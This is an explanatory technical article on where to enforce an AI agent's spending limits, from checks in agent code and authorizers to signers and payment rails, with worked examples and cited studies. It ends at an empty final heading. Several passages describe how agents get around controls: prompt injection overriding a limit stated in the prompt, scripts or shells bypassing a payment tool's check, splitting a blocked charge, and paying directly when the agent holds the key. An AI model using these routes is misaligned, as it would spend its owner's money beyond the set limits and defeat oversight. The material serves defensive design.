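# Where to enforce an AI agent's spending limits: checks in agent code or controls at the payment rail

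## Where a spending limit can be checked on the way from decision to payment

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as functions that search the web, run code or call a paid service. An agent can buy a dataset, rent computing time or pay an invoice without a person at the checkout, so the owner of the money usually sets a spending limit, which caps how much the agent may pay per payment, period, payee or task.

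A spending limit has an effect only where some component checks a proposed payment against it and can stop the payment. In one design, before making a payment, the agent asks an authorizer, a service outside the agent, whether the payment is within the limit. In another, the payment rail enforces the limit. The rail is the system that moves the money, such as a card network with its issuing banks, a bank transfer system or a blockchain. The rail refuses any payment outside the limit, so the limit holds whatever the agent's code does.

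For example, a research agent might buy data at $2 a call. Its owner limits it to $5 per payment and $100 per day, enough for fifty calls.

### The path of one payment

The payment starts as text. When the agent needs a series of commodity prices, the model writes a tool call that specifies a function, a supplier and an amount of $2. At this stage, only the model can prevent the payment, by not writing the call, because the payment doesn't exist anywhere else yet.

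The next place is the agent's own code, the ordinary program around the model that reads the tool call and runs the function. A developer can add a few lines there that compare the amount with $5 and the day's total with $100. The agent framework presented in *Concordat* (2026) keeps a budget here. Its runners, the loops that drive the model, deduct tokens and tool calls automatically, but they have no model prices, so the application has to report the dollars spent. A run is meant to stop once any limited amount reaches zero, but in version 0.0.3 the runners did not stop when the dollar budget ran out. In that version, giving a sub-agent a negative amount also increased the parent's budget. Version 0.0.4 fixed both bugs.

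The agent's code may send the request to an authorizer or a gateway. An authorizer, which is outside the payment path, receives a description of the payment and approves or rejects it. It may also make a reservation, which sets the amount aside so that two simultaneous requests cannot spend the same money. With a gateway, the payment request itself has to pass through, and the gateway blocks a payment by not forwarding the request.

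The next place to check a limit is the signer, the component that holds the key or credential the rail requires for a payment. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) points out that an ordinary blockchain wallet is a poor fit for an autonomous agent because whoever holds the private key has unilateral control. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) recommends that a wallet serving agents refuse to sign anything that grants more than the current mandate. A mandate is a signed record of what a user allowed an agent to buy, which other parties can verify. The paper examines one permit that, once signed, lets anyone who holds it send up to 25 USDC (a digital token worth about a dollar) to any address, with no expiry. Signing that permit would break the research agent's $5 limit before any money moved.

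The payment rail is the last place where a payment can be refused; a card issuer, for example, can decline a charge. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish three places to put the limit on a blockchain: a contract that mediates the agent's calls, an allowance on the token itself, and a smart account, whose own program decides which payments are valid. A smart account may also accept session keys, which are secondary keys that can sign only within limits the owner has set. But a rail can apply only the rules it receives in a form it can process. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) examines this gap for mandates under Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The blockchain check covers only the fields of the structure that the wallet signed. If the mandate contains a constraint which that structure does not encode, enforcement falls to whoever holds the signature, perhaps the agent's runtime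 or the merchant's server, and possibly to nobody. A $100 daily limit that appears only in the mandate is therefore not enforced by the rail, even if the rail could enforce such a limit.

After settlement there is nothing left to refuse, and the owner has to seek a refund or open a dispute.

A design can check one payment at several of these points. In a worked example from *Provable Authority* (2026), an agent with limits of $5,000 and $25,000 proposes paying a routine invoice of $3,800. A ledger reserves the $3,800, and a gateway issues a single-use authorization for that transaction only. An adapter in front of the rail then recomputes the transaction's fingerprint, uses up the authorization and submits the payment. The agent never holds unrestricted credentials for the bank account, the wallet or the rail.

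Data purchases like the research agent's increasingly run over x402, an open protocol that Coinbase released in May 2025. It uses the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which had been reserved since the 1990s. According to Coinbase's *x402* documentation, the agent first requests a resource, and the server replies with a 402 and a header listing the payments it would accept. The agent picks one, signs a payment and sends it with a repeat of the request. The server checks the payment, either locally or through a facilitator, a service that verifies and executes payments for sellers. If the check succeeds, the server does the work, then the server or the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and the agent receives the data with a settlement receipt. The payment is a fixed amount under the scheme called *exact*, while the *upto* scheme lets the seller draw any amount up to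 a ceiling, depending on use.

Yoo (2026) stresses in *x402* that funds move only at the settlement step of that sequence, because the 402 reply is just an offer and verification is read-only. The agent's side can therefore refuse a payment after it reads the price and before it signs. The later checks by the server and the facilitator protect the seller, because they compare the payment with terms that the server set. If the server charges $250 for a call, it will accept a valid payment of $250. Yoo counts 75.41 million x402 transactions worth $24.24 million over thirty days, or about 32 cents each, and nobody will approve payments that small by hand.

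Version 2 of x402 added lifecycle hooks, which let a developer run custom code before a payment goes out. A spending limit is easy to add there, but the check is cooperative, meaning it takes effect only if the agent's code calls it and blocks the payment when the check fails.

### Three ways to exceed the limit

Whether cooperation is enough depends on how the agent goes wrong.

A buggy agent tries to stay within its limit but makes a mistaken payment. For example, the research agent means to authorize at most $2.50 for a $2 call, but misplaces the decimal point and offers $250. A check that enforces a $5 limit anywhere before settlement would catch this. The agent's own code is a good place for the check, as long as the bug isn't in the check itself.

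A looping agent repeats a payment or a paid call without a stopping point. Suppose the research agent does not recognize the supplier's answer as valid and tries again every three seconds. At $2 a call, it spends $40 a minute and reaches its $100 daily limit in two and a half minutes; without that limit, it would spend $2,400 in an hour. Each payment passes the $5 check, so to stop the loop, some component has to keep a running total and refuse the fifty-first call. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalog of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, notes that the dollar cost of a language-model call is determined only afterwards, by the provider's tokenizer and price list, so a check made in advance has to use a cautious estimate. The research agent doesn't need an estimate because it pays a flat $2 per call.

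A non-cooperative agent skips the check or ignores its result. It may have been compromised, it may be pursuing another goal, or someone may have manipulated it, most simply through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a web page that it reads. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports a 47.0% attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark without its defense. In this third case, the research agent holds a working key and skips the check, so the payment goes through even if the check is flawless.

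Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, complained that designers had built the operating systems of the day for a benign environment, with controls meant to contain accidents and errors. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), he wrote that these systems gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against a user who set out to break in. He rejected the argument that a shared machine must be secure because it already has to protect itself and its users from "buggy" programs. A spending check in agent code has much the same weakness, since it gives limited protection against mistakes and almost none against a deliberate attempt to get around it.

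### The reference monitor

Anderson's panel proposed the reference monitor as adequate protection for a computer shared by users with different clearances. This mechanism checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. It must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough that people can analyze and test it completely.

The reasons apply to payments almost unchanged. If a program can alter the mechanism, the mechanism's decisions can't be trusted. If some programs run with the check suspended, they become part of the mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and small. And if nobody can establish that the mechanism works in all cases, there is no basis for certifying the system. Anderson applied the test to a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each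 user program to its own memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that confinement switched off when it acted on a user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

The requirement that the check always run is called complete mediation, meaning that every path to the protected action passes through the check. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the reference monitor to agents and cites complete mediation from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 design principles. For a spending limit, the protected action is the payment. It is easy to guard only the payment *tool*, but an agent often has other ways to act. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI)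 and found that the access checks sat in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the command shell. Similarly, the research agent's payment tool could enforce the $5 limit while the model writes a short script that calls the supplier with the same key.

A limit written in the prompt is even weaker. An owner can put "never pay more than $5" in the agent's instructions, and many will because it is easy. Li and colleagues conclude that rules in the prompt satisfy none of Anderson's requirements. The model may never compare a payment with $5, because the instruction is only one of many inputs that affect its next output. The instruction can also be lost when the software compresses a long conversation to save space. It shares the model's context with every web page the agent reads, and the model does not reliably separate instructions from data, so a hostile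 page can override it. Nor can anyone verify the limit by testing the model on every input that might precede a payment.

Stating a spending limit in the prompt lowers the odds of a $250 payment but does not rule one out. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave models tasks with budgets in cost units. On 72 questions that cheap sources could answer, with a budget of 90, Sonnet spent an average of 122, Gemini 116 and GPT-5.4 34. When the budget rose to 480, Gemini bought expensive research it did not need in 19.4% of cases. GPT-5.4 tended to underspend, and on questions that did require the expensive step, it took that step in only 3 of 115 cases, even with ample money. Stronger models may handle budgets only somewhat better. In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues asked five frontier agents to predict how much budget they still needed, and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between an agent's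 strength and its budget-awareness. They also found that training can improve that awareness. It is still reasonable to state the limit in the prompt, since doing so probably prevents some refused payments.

### What the check depends on

Moving the check out of the model and into a separate service can meet two of Anderson's requirements. If the research agent's authorizer runs on its own server, the agent cannot alter it, and if it is only a few hundred lines long, an auditor can read it. But if the agent's process also holds the payment key, it can send a $250 payment that the authorizer has rejected, and the rail will accept it. The external authorizer is then still a cooperative check and fails the requirement that it always be invoked, because the agent can pay without it.

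Whether an agent can bypass a checking service depends on how the service is deployed. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a proxy that sits between an agent and its tool server and examines each tool call. The paper claims that ARM provides complete mediation, meaning that no action avoids the check, because ARM is the only proxy between the two and the deployment leaves no other path. The claim would fail if the agent also had a shell, a network connection and a payment key, since it could then pay without going through ARM. Hempel and colleagues make the point more generally: a defense that checks calls to a declared set of tools can only assume that its deployment provides complete mediation. Their own monitor runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine and examines every file and network operation that leaves it, which adds about 1.2 milliseconds to each network request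 and doesn't require the agent's cooperation or knowledge. This design also assumes that the agent has no way out except the monitored channels.

The two designs therefore differ in whether the refusal depends on the agent's cooperation, which the check's distance from the model does not determine. A gateway or signer a few steps before the rail can enforce a limit on an uncooperative agent if it alone holds the key, while a remote authorizer constrains only an agent that consults it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends placing hard constraints such as spending caps as close to the wallet as possible, so that they stay enforceable when the software directing the agent misbehaves. An operator can test which kind of check a deployment has by deleting the line of agent code that calls it, attempting a $250 payment, and seeing whether the payment fails.

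## How an agent asks an authorizer before it spends

Suppose the research agent has spent $90 of its $100 daily limit and is about to buy a dataset from a supplier that charges by use, up to $5. Before paying, the agent's code sends the authorizer a request with the amount, payee and purpose. The authorizer checks the request against the owner's rules, reserves $5 and approves the request. The agent pays, and the supplier charges $2. The agent's code reports the charge, and the authorizer records $2 as spent and returns the other $3 to the budget.

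Prepaid phone service works the same way. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019), an internet standard for prepaid billing, defines credit control as checking that credit is available, reserving it, deducting it when the service is complete, and refunding the unused part. Ordinary accounting protocols were not enough for prepaid customers because they reported usage only after the service had started. Cycles, an open protocol for agent budgets, applies the same steps to single model calls. In its example, an agent reserves $0.005 for a call, reports an actual cost of $0.0042 and gets the difference back.

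The rules can cover more than the amount. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that spend a person's cryptocurrency, runs eight checks in a fixed order: the size of the payment, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the method, whether this is the agent's first payment, the balance that would remain, and the daily, weekly and monthly totals. A request that fails goes to the owner's phone for approval. If an owner has several policies active, only one has to permit the payment, so a forgotten policy that allows $50 payments would override a newer one that allows $5.

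An authorizer also needs to know what the agent is actually about to pay. Roman's *Mandate* (here a product name) documents an authorizer whose main endpoint requires an action and a reason but makes the amount and payee optional. If a request omits the amount, the authorizer can't check it against the spending limit. In *TrustBound*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built a payment service that takes the payment details from the merchant's authenticated checkout, so it rejects a signed $200 checkout that arrives with a separate claim of $1.

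Some authorizers also let an agent check a purchase in advance without reserving anything. PolicyLayer's *What is Pre-Authorization for Agent Payments?* describes an agent that asks whether it may spend $50 at a vendor before it constructs the transaction. The answer is advisory, and a second check at execution decides whether the payment goes through. *Agent libOS* (2026) also separates a preflight check, which holds no quota, from a durable reservation. The preflight check saves the agent from planning a purchase it can't afford, but another agent may spend the money before the first one pays.

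### The admission rule

Let B be the budget, *spent* the total of recorded charges, *reserved* the total of open reservations, and r_i the amount the authorizer would set aside for payment i. The authorizer admits payment i only if

spent + reserved + r_i ≤ B

The research agent's last $10 might go as follows, if it runs several calls at once:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
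| Start | $90 | $0 | $10 |
| Call 1, ceiling $5: admitted | $90 | $5 | $5 |
| Call 2, ceiling $5: admitted | $90 | $10 | $0 |
| Call 3, price $2: refused | $90 | $10 | $0 |
| Call 1 settles at $2 | $92 | $5 | $3 |
| Call 3 again: admitted | $92 | $7 | $1 |

The rule keeps total cost within B as long as the actual cost c_i of each payment is no more than its reservation r_i. At the start, *spent* + *reserved* is zero. Admitting a payment raises this sum by r_i, which the rule allows only if the sum stays within B. Settling a payment removes r_i from *reserved* and adds c_i to *spent*, so the sum stays the same or falls. The sum therefore never exceeds B, and neither does *spent*, which is at most the sum.

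The argument covers only payments that the agent submits to the authorizer. Any other payment is missing from both totals, so it adds to the real cost while the ledger still satisfies the rule.

The condition c_i ≤ r_i is easy to meet for a fixed-price purchase but harder for a model call. *Token Budgets* proves the same bound for model calls, but it assumes that the estimate never undercounts the input and that the provider respects the output cap, reports charges truthfully and keeps prices fixed during the session. The output-cap assumption fails for reasoning models, because providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the cap does not limit.

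If a charge exceeds its reservation, the authorizer should still record the full amount, so that it refuses new requests once the budget is gone. The overspend then cannot exceed the total amount by which charges ran over their reservations, counting only payments that were still open when the authorizer last approved a request. Cycles has an option that lets a charge exceed its reservation and records the difference as debt, up to a set overdraft limit.

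Large reservations avoid the problem but tie up money. The default estimator in *Token Budgets* reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. On a prepaid account, a thousand sessions a day at $0.50 each would need about $3,000 in reservations. An adaptive estimator lowered the median to 2.11. Counting tokens with the provider's own tokenizer brought the ratio close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each spend.

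### Three sub-agents and ten dollars

Agents often hand parts of a task to sub-agents that run at the same time. Say $10 remains in a shared budget and three sub-agents each want to make a $6 payment. If all three check the balance before any of them pays, each sees $10, concludes that $6 fits, and pays. Together they spend $18, even though each check was correct when it was made.

The ledger may not show the overspend. If each sub-agent subtracts $6 from the $10 it read and writes back the result, the final balance is $4. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the same example with one remaining unit. The unit is spent once on each of two disconnected copies of the ledger, and after the copies synchronize, both show a plausible balance of zero.

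An atomic reservation prevents this because the authorizer checks the budget and reserves the amount in a single step, handling no other request in between. The first sub-agent's request reserves $6. The authorizer then refuses the second and third requests because only $4 is available, so only $6 is spent. In AESP, the same step also reserves the amount in the daily, weekly and monthly totals. Cycles requires a reservation to be atomic across all the budgets it affects, so that a request can't use up part of an agent's budget and then fail against its company's.

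The refused sub-agents still have work to do. In a developer forum thread, *Multi-agent crews and runaway spend*, one participant asks whether a refusal should stop the whole group of agents or make the one that asked switch to a cheaper option. The participant calls graceful refusal the hardest part to get right. In this example, one of the two refused sub-agents could look for a source that costs $4.

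### Retries and lost replies

Networks lose messages, so an agent sometimes has to repeat a request without knowing whether the first one worked. If it repeats a payment that went through, it pays twice. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique value that the client attaches to a request and sends again with each retry. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that if a charge succeeded but the reply got lost, the payment company's server returns the saved result when the client retries, and the customer pays once. The authorizer needs the same protection, or a repeated request will reserve the money twice.

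Keys have limits, though. Stripe returns an error if a retry's parameters differ from the original's, which catches some mistakes. But it may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. An agent that resumes a stalled task two days later could therefore pay again. Keys also don't stop a looping agent whose code generates a new key for each tool call, because each repetition looks like a new purchase. Deriving the key from what the agent is paying for, such as an invoice number, would catch that loop. Zhu and Wang add that a key does not control who may spend the money, so two requests with different keys can still draw on the same dollar unless the authorizer ties each key to its own reservation.

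A timeout is harder to handle because the authorizer has to decide what to do with the reservation. Zhu and Wang describe a budget for two paid operations, one each for workers A and B. B spends its share. A sends its payment and gets no reply, so the controller treats A as failed and refunds A's share. B spends the refund, and then A's original payment completes, so the workers have made three payments from a budget for two.

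A longer timeout does not solve this, because when it expires the controller still cannot distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the reservation in place until there is either a receipt or proof that the payment did not happen and no longer can. If neither arrives, the system writes the money off.

Other designs also count an uncertain payment against the budget. The draft standard *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, charges for an operation whose outcome is unknown if it may have had an external effect. *Agent libOS* charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement, and releases the reservation if it can certify that the operation never started. AESP turns the reservation into a debit as soon as it releases a signed transaction, because the agent could still broadcast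 it. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for agent permissions, is the strictest of these. It charges the quota before the tool runs and never gives it back, even if the tool fails. This is simple and safe, but an agent with permission for one payment loses that permission if a network error makes the payment fail. Agenra's proofs also assume one call at a time, so they don't cover the race among sub-agents.

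By contrast, a reservation on Mandate's older endpoint expires if the agent has not broadcast the payment within 15 minutes, and the quota becomes available again. The agent is supposed to report each broadcast. If it crashes after sending the money but before reporting it, and the authorizer doesn't find the transaction some other way, the authorizer could release quota that the agent has already spent.

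When a payment's outcome is uncertain, someone has to ask the payment provider whether it went through. Nandi and colleagues give the example of a $200 hotel booking where the reply to the payment request never arrives. Their service records a claim on the payment before sending it, so a retry cannot send it again. They tested five scripted clients on eight cases each, using a simulated provider. Each client sent between 8 and 24 payment requests but caused exactly eight attempts to collect money. Clients that only retried or polled the stored status resolved none of their cases, because neither action gets new information from the provider. Clients that requested reconciliation with the provider resolved six of their eight cases, and in the other two the payment was still pending.

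### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

If the sub-agents can't all reach a shared ledger, the owner can divide the budget in advance. Splitting $10 equally among three sub-agents gives each $3.33, which prevents overspending but also blocks any $6 payment. Zhu and Wang accept this limitation for a sub-agent that loses contact with the coordinator. That sub-agent can spend only money already set aside for it, because if two disconnected sub-agents could draw on the same dollar, neither would know whether the other had already spent it. While sub-agents remain connected, they can transfer unused money to each other.

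Sub-agents can have sub-agents of their own. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires each agent's budget to cover its own costs plus the budgets it gives to its children. An agent without children stays within its own budget. If each child and its descendants together stay within the child's budget, then the parent and all its descendants stay within the parent's. The same reasoning applies at every level up to the top, so the whole group stays within the original amount.

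A parent agent has to give up whatever budget it passes to a sub-agent. A permission to spend up to $6 is easy to copy, and two sub-agents with copies can spend $12 between them. In AESP, a sub-agent's limit comes out of the parent's remaining budget, and every payment by the sub-agent also counts against the parent. *Token Budgets* implements the transfer in the programming language Rust so that splitting a budget uses up the original, and code that tries to spend the original afterwards does not compile.

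Nandi and colleagues' service takes back a task's allowance only if nobody has claimed it. A coordinator claims the allowance before any work begins. If it claims $300 of a $500 trip and then retires the allowance, the $300 stays reserved because a payment may be under way or complete.

### When the authorizer is unreachable

An agent needs a rule for what to do when its authorizer is down. Telecom operators face the same choice, and the Diameter software documented by Alianza offers three settings: terminate, continue, or retry and then terminate. Mandate tells the agent to stop, retry three times at 30-second intervals, and then report that it cannot pay until the server recovers.

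When an agent can't reach the authorizer, it should usually stop spending by default. Stopping the research agent for ten minutes delays some data, whereas the loop that costs $40 a minute would spend $400 in that time if it were allowed to continue. An attacker could also easily get around the limit by blocking the agent's connection to the authorizer. But delay is harmful for some tasks, such as renewing a server before it shuts down. For those tasks, the owner can set aside a small allowance in advance for the agent to spend when it can't reach the authorizer. Losses during an outage then can't exceed the allowance, provided that the agent's code enforces it.

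### The case for asking first

The strongest argument for an authorizer is that it can take into account what a payment is for. A bank or blockchain may receive only an amount, a recipient and a signature. Roman gives the example of a $499 transfer to a new address, which a session key with a $500 limit would allow. Mandate also checks the agent's stated reason, and blocks this payment because the reason includes a claim of urgency and an instruction not to verify it, which match Mandate's patterns for prompt injection. This check helps only when the manipulation shows in the text. A manipulated agent that gave "Invoice #127" as its reason would pass, so the stated reason is more useful for flagging suspicious payments than for proving that a payment is legitimate.

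An authorizer can also add up spending across rails. If the research agent pays one supplier by card, another over x402 and a third by bank transfer, each rail's limit covers only the payments on that rail, so three separate $100 limits allow $300. A single ledger can hold the total to $100, but it needs exchange rates when the currencies differ. AESP avoids conversion by keeping a separate limit for each asset, so it cannot cap the combined total across assets.

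Some tasks are useful only if every payment goes through. An agent with $400 to spend might book a $300 flight and then try to book a $200 hotel. An authorizer that considers one payment at a time approves the flight and refuses the hotel, which leaves the owner with a flight but no room. If the agent first asks to reserve $500 for the whole trip, the authorizer refuses before the agent buys anything.

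Reserving for a task also protects later steps from earlier ones. Shivakumar and colleagues show that an early call can easily use up a permission that a later call needs. Their agent may delete object A once and object B once, and the system uses the first permission that fits. The owner then widens the B permission to cover either object. Deleting A now uses up the widened permission, so deleting B fails because the remaining permission covers only A, even though the owner only added to what the agent could do. The agent could also now delete A twice. Similarly, if an owner extends a hotel budget to cover flights, an early flight booking could use up the money needed for a hotel.

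Finally, an authorizer can give a reason for a refusal. Mandate returns different codes when a payment is too large, when the daily quota has run out and when the recipient is not on the list. The research agent could buy a smaller dataset if the payment is too large, or wait until tomorrow if the quota has run out, but it would need the owner to deal with an unlisted recipient. Without a reason, an agent is more likely to retry the same payment.

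### Whether to show the agent its limit

A refusal that gives a reason can also reveal the limit, and developers disagree about whether the agent should know it. *Why Your Agent Shouldn't Know Its Own Spending Limits*, by PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway, argues that an agent told its limit is £50,000 a day will treat that as money to use. If a £600 charge is blocked, the agent may split it into two charges of £300. PolicyLayer's example refusal, "Charge exceeds per-call policy", contains no number.

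The essay offers no measurements, and results from other work are mixed. In EcoAgent-Bench, a larger budget led Gemini to spend more, but not GPT-5.4. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that agents shown their remaining budget changed strategy as it shrank and got better results with fewer resources. In one case, an agent without that information searched by brute force, used up its budget and failed to answer the question.

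Showing an agent its budget does not ensure that the agent keeps to it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gave agents their total and remaining budgets for steps, tokens and API calls. Models without further training complied only weakly, and ordinary training on the task did not fix this. Training with rewards that depended on the budget improved both compliance and success within the budget, even for budget sizes not used in training. Lin and colleagues also want agents to raise an alert when they are unlikely to finish within the budget. A travel-booking agent could then warn its owner before buying a flight.

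Secrecy probably protects less than PolicyLayer suggests. An agent doesn't need to know the limit to split a payment, because it can simply try £300 after a refusal at £600. If the authorizer lets the agent check amounts freely before paying, ten checks are enough to find a limit between £1 and £1,024 to the nearest pound. A cap on the daily total stops the splitting whether or not the agent knows the cap. The evidence that agents plan better when they can see a budget is stronger than the evidence that they abuse it, although the planning evidence comes mostly from budgets for tool calls and tokens, not real money. An owner worried about both poor planning and abuse can show the agent a $20 budget for the task and have the authorizer enforce the $100 daily limit without disclosing it.

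### The key on the agent's machine

All of this depends on the agent asking the authorizer. Mandate provides its instructions as a skill, a text file that an agent loads to learn how to use a service. Mandate instructs the agent, "You MUST call /validate before EVERY transaction," and promises the owner that "your private key NEVER leaves your machine."

The two statements describe a cooperative check. Mandate's default policy allows up to $100 per transaction, so it would refuse a $250 payment if the agent asked. But an agent that doesn't ask can sign the payment itself, and the blockchain will accept it. Roman acknowledges this in the skill, where he writes that without hooks "there is no enforcement layer". The security scan in the skill's registry also describes enforcement without hooks as voluntary.

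Mandate offers plugins that use hooks, which are code that the agent platform runs before or after each tool call. The plugin for Claude Code blocks payment tools until the agent has validated a payment, which creates a token that lasts 15 minutes. This helps when an agent fails to ask first, but the plugin only checks for a valid token in a local file. Unless the token is tied to a particular payment, validating a $2 purchase would also unblock a $250 one. The hook also has to recognize payments, and it may miss one made by a script the agent wrote.

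Mandate also has a circuit breaker, which trips when a transaction on the blockchain doesn't match what the agent validated. Mandate then rejects the agent's requests, but an agent that has stopped sending requests can still pay.

The authorizer's records cannot show payments that bypass it. Nandi and colleagues ran a simulation twice and added a payment that bypassed their service in one of the runs. The service's readings were identical in both runs, although the provider collected 200 cents without the extra payment and 300 cents with it. To find the difference, the owner would have to compare the ledger with the account after the money had moved.

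Nandi and colleagues' design prevents such payments by letting only the payment service hold the provider credentials, and AESP puts both the policy checks and the signing code behind a barrier the agent cannot cross. Wang states that the guarantee is void if an agent can call the signing functions directly. The barrier is easy to leave out. When Nandi and colleagues tried an early prototype with Stripe's test system, the client ran under the same user account as the payment service and could read the service's key.

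## What happens to checks in agent code when agents loop, race or skip them

Agents also overspend when nobody is trying to get around the limit. *Token Budgets*, a June 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Sajjad Khan, catalogs 63 confirmed overruns from 21 open-source agent projects, each based on a public bug report. The overruns involve the cost of running models, not purchases from merchants, but a loop that repeats a paid call drains an account the same way in either case.

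### Overruns that users have reported

The catalog also has 47 entries without a confirmed overrun. In most of these, a framework's developers acknowledged a gap or a user asked for a budget control. Of all 110 entries, 27 involve retry loops, in which an agent repeats a step that keeps failing. Another 22 involve costs that the software hid or miscounted, 12 involve frameworks without a working budget control, and 11 involve work delegated to several sub-agents. The rest have causes such as prompts that grow with every step. In one case, a language model serving as an observer component processed up to two million tokens in a single call.

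These counts are approximate. A second person sorted the entries without seeing the first person's labels. Their agreement was 0.84 on the type of report but only 0.44 on the cause, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So the gap between 27 retry loops and 22 hidden costs is too small to mean much.

One user lost about $2,150, which was the largest loss in the catalog and made up most of its total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after it got stuck in a loop while compacting its conversation.

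The catalog cannot be used to estimate how common overruns are, because projects were selected partly for having bug reports about runaway costs, and the search used terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway". It also omits closed products. Entries rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects grew too. In a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without first searching for cost problems, 12 had at least one relevant report. This suggests that the failures also occur outside the selected projects, although one person classified all the reports in that sample, and a report does not indicate how many other users overspent.

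Developers often fixed the bugs within a day or two. The catalog has no case where a fix arrived before somebody had paid, but it is a collection of overruns, so such a case would almost never be included.

### Why step limits and late checks overshoot

*Token Budgets* also tests the checks developers use against loops. It recreates a reported failure in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, where an agent keeps retrying after an error. Each setup ran the task 30 times with Claude Sonnet 4 and a cap of $0.02. Three setups relied on step limits: 20 steps in LangGraph, five iterations in CrewAI and four turns in AutoGen. Two others tracked cost, one through LiteLLM, a proxy that forwards model calls, and the other through a callback added to LangGraph. All five exceeded the cap in every run. The paper's own Rust library, which reserves an estimated cost before each call, never exceeded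 it.

The result of thirty out of thirty is weaker evidence than it sounds because the runs used a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model produce nearly the same output each time. Each setup therefore provides roughly one independent observation. A separate test of the library varied the temperature over 160 runs, with no overspending and no wrongly refused calls.

A second test used a smaller cap of $0.0054 and three cheaper models, with ten runs per combination. It gave these average costs as a share of the cap:

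| Check | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | no run finished |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost callback, after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM, after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Rust library, before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

A step limit can overshoot a spending cap because it doesn't count money. CrewAI's five iterations cost less than the cap with GPT-4o mini, but with Claude Haiku they cost 7.5 cents against a cap of about half a cent. None of these step limits is meant to cap spending, but the test includes them because developers in the catalog had used them to do so. For the research agent, a limit of fifty calls holds spending to $100 only while each call costs $2. If the supplier raises its price to $5, the same limit allows $250.

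Step counters can also fail to trigger. All ten CrewAI runs with Llama ended in errors because the model wrote malformed tool calls and the framework's internal retries ran out before the iteration limit took effect.

The callback and LiteLLM do count money, but they record a call's cost only after it returns. Suppose the research agent has spent $98 of its $100 and calls the supplier that charges up to $5 by use. A late check compares $98 with $100 and allows the call. The supplier charges $5, bringing the total to $103, and the check blocks only later calls. If calls run one at a time and each costs at most c, a late check keeps the total below B + c, because it admits a call only while recorded spending is below the budget B. If k calls can be open at once, the bound rises to B + kc, because all k can be admitted before any of their charges are recorded.

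One extra call is often a small problem. The 168% in the table looks bad because the cap was tiny, and the excess was about a third of a cent. With a $100 budget and $2 calls, the same flaw costs at most $2. But a late check can't prevent a single large mistake, such as the misplaced decimal point, because it runs after the $250 has been spent.

### What a cautious estimate leaves unspent

A check before the call applies the admission rule to an estimate, so it can stop the agent too early and leave almost a full reservation unspent. With the supplier that charges by use, the research agent has to stop when less than $5 remains, even if most charges turn out to be $2.

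*Token Budgets* reports one trial on Rig, an existing Rust framework for agents, with a budget of $0.05 for 40 small tasks. The library served 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent $0.0404. The tasks it served cost about $0.0018 each, but it reserved 5.64 times that, or roughly a cent per task, so it stopped with almost a cent left, enough for about five more average tasks. Without a limit, all 40 tasks would have cost an estimated $0.073.

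With a very small cap, a conservative check can block the whole task. The 0% for Claude Haiku in the table means the library blocked the first call because its cost estimate already exceeded the cap. In a separate sweep without a cap, Claude Haiku ended the task on its own after three steps, having spent 66% of that cap amount, so the budget could probably have covered the task that the library blocked.

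Agents overspend again when the estimates are too low. In a Python simulation of the same method with a cruder estimate, spending reached 168% of the cap with Claude Haiku and 153% with Llama. The Rust library doubles its estimates for Anthropic's models because some complex prompts used 1.88 times as many tokens as the basic estimate. This margin had no benefit on the ordinary retry task, where the library never overspent in 75 runs with multipliers from 1 to 3. Over that range, the share of reserved money that it used fell from 60% to 30%. An operator who knows the agent's prompts well could choose a smaller margin, but would risk overspending when the prompts change.

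Hidden reasoning tokens make the problem worse. Reservations for some calls to reasoning models were 12 to 40 times the actual cost. For such models, *Token Budgets* recommends the provider's own caps as the first control.

A good estimate doesn't help if the recorded charge is wrong. In the paper's simulation of 1,000 sessions where a provider reported only half of what it charged, 666 exceeded the cap. When the provider reported a fifth, every session exceeded it, by 138% on average. Comparing the record with the actual bill after every third call reduced the average excess to 23%. Code can correct a false record only if it has another source for the charges.

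### Three calls at once

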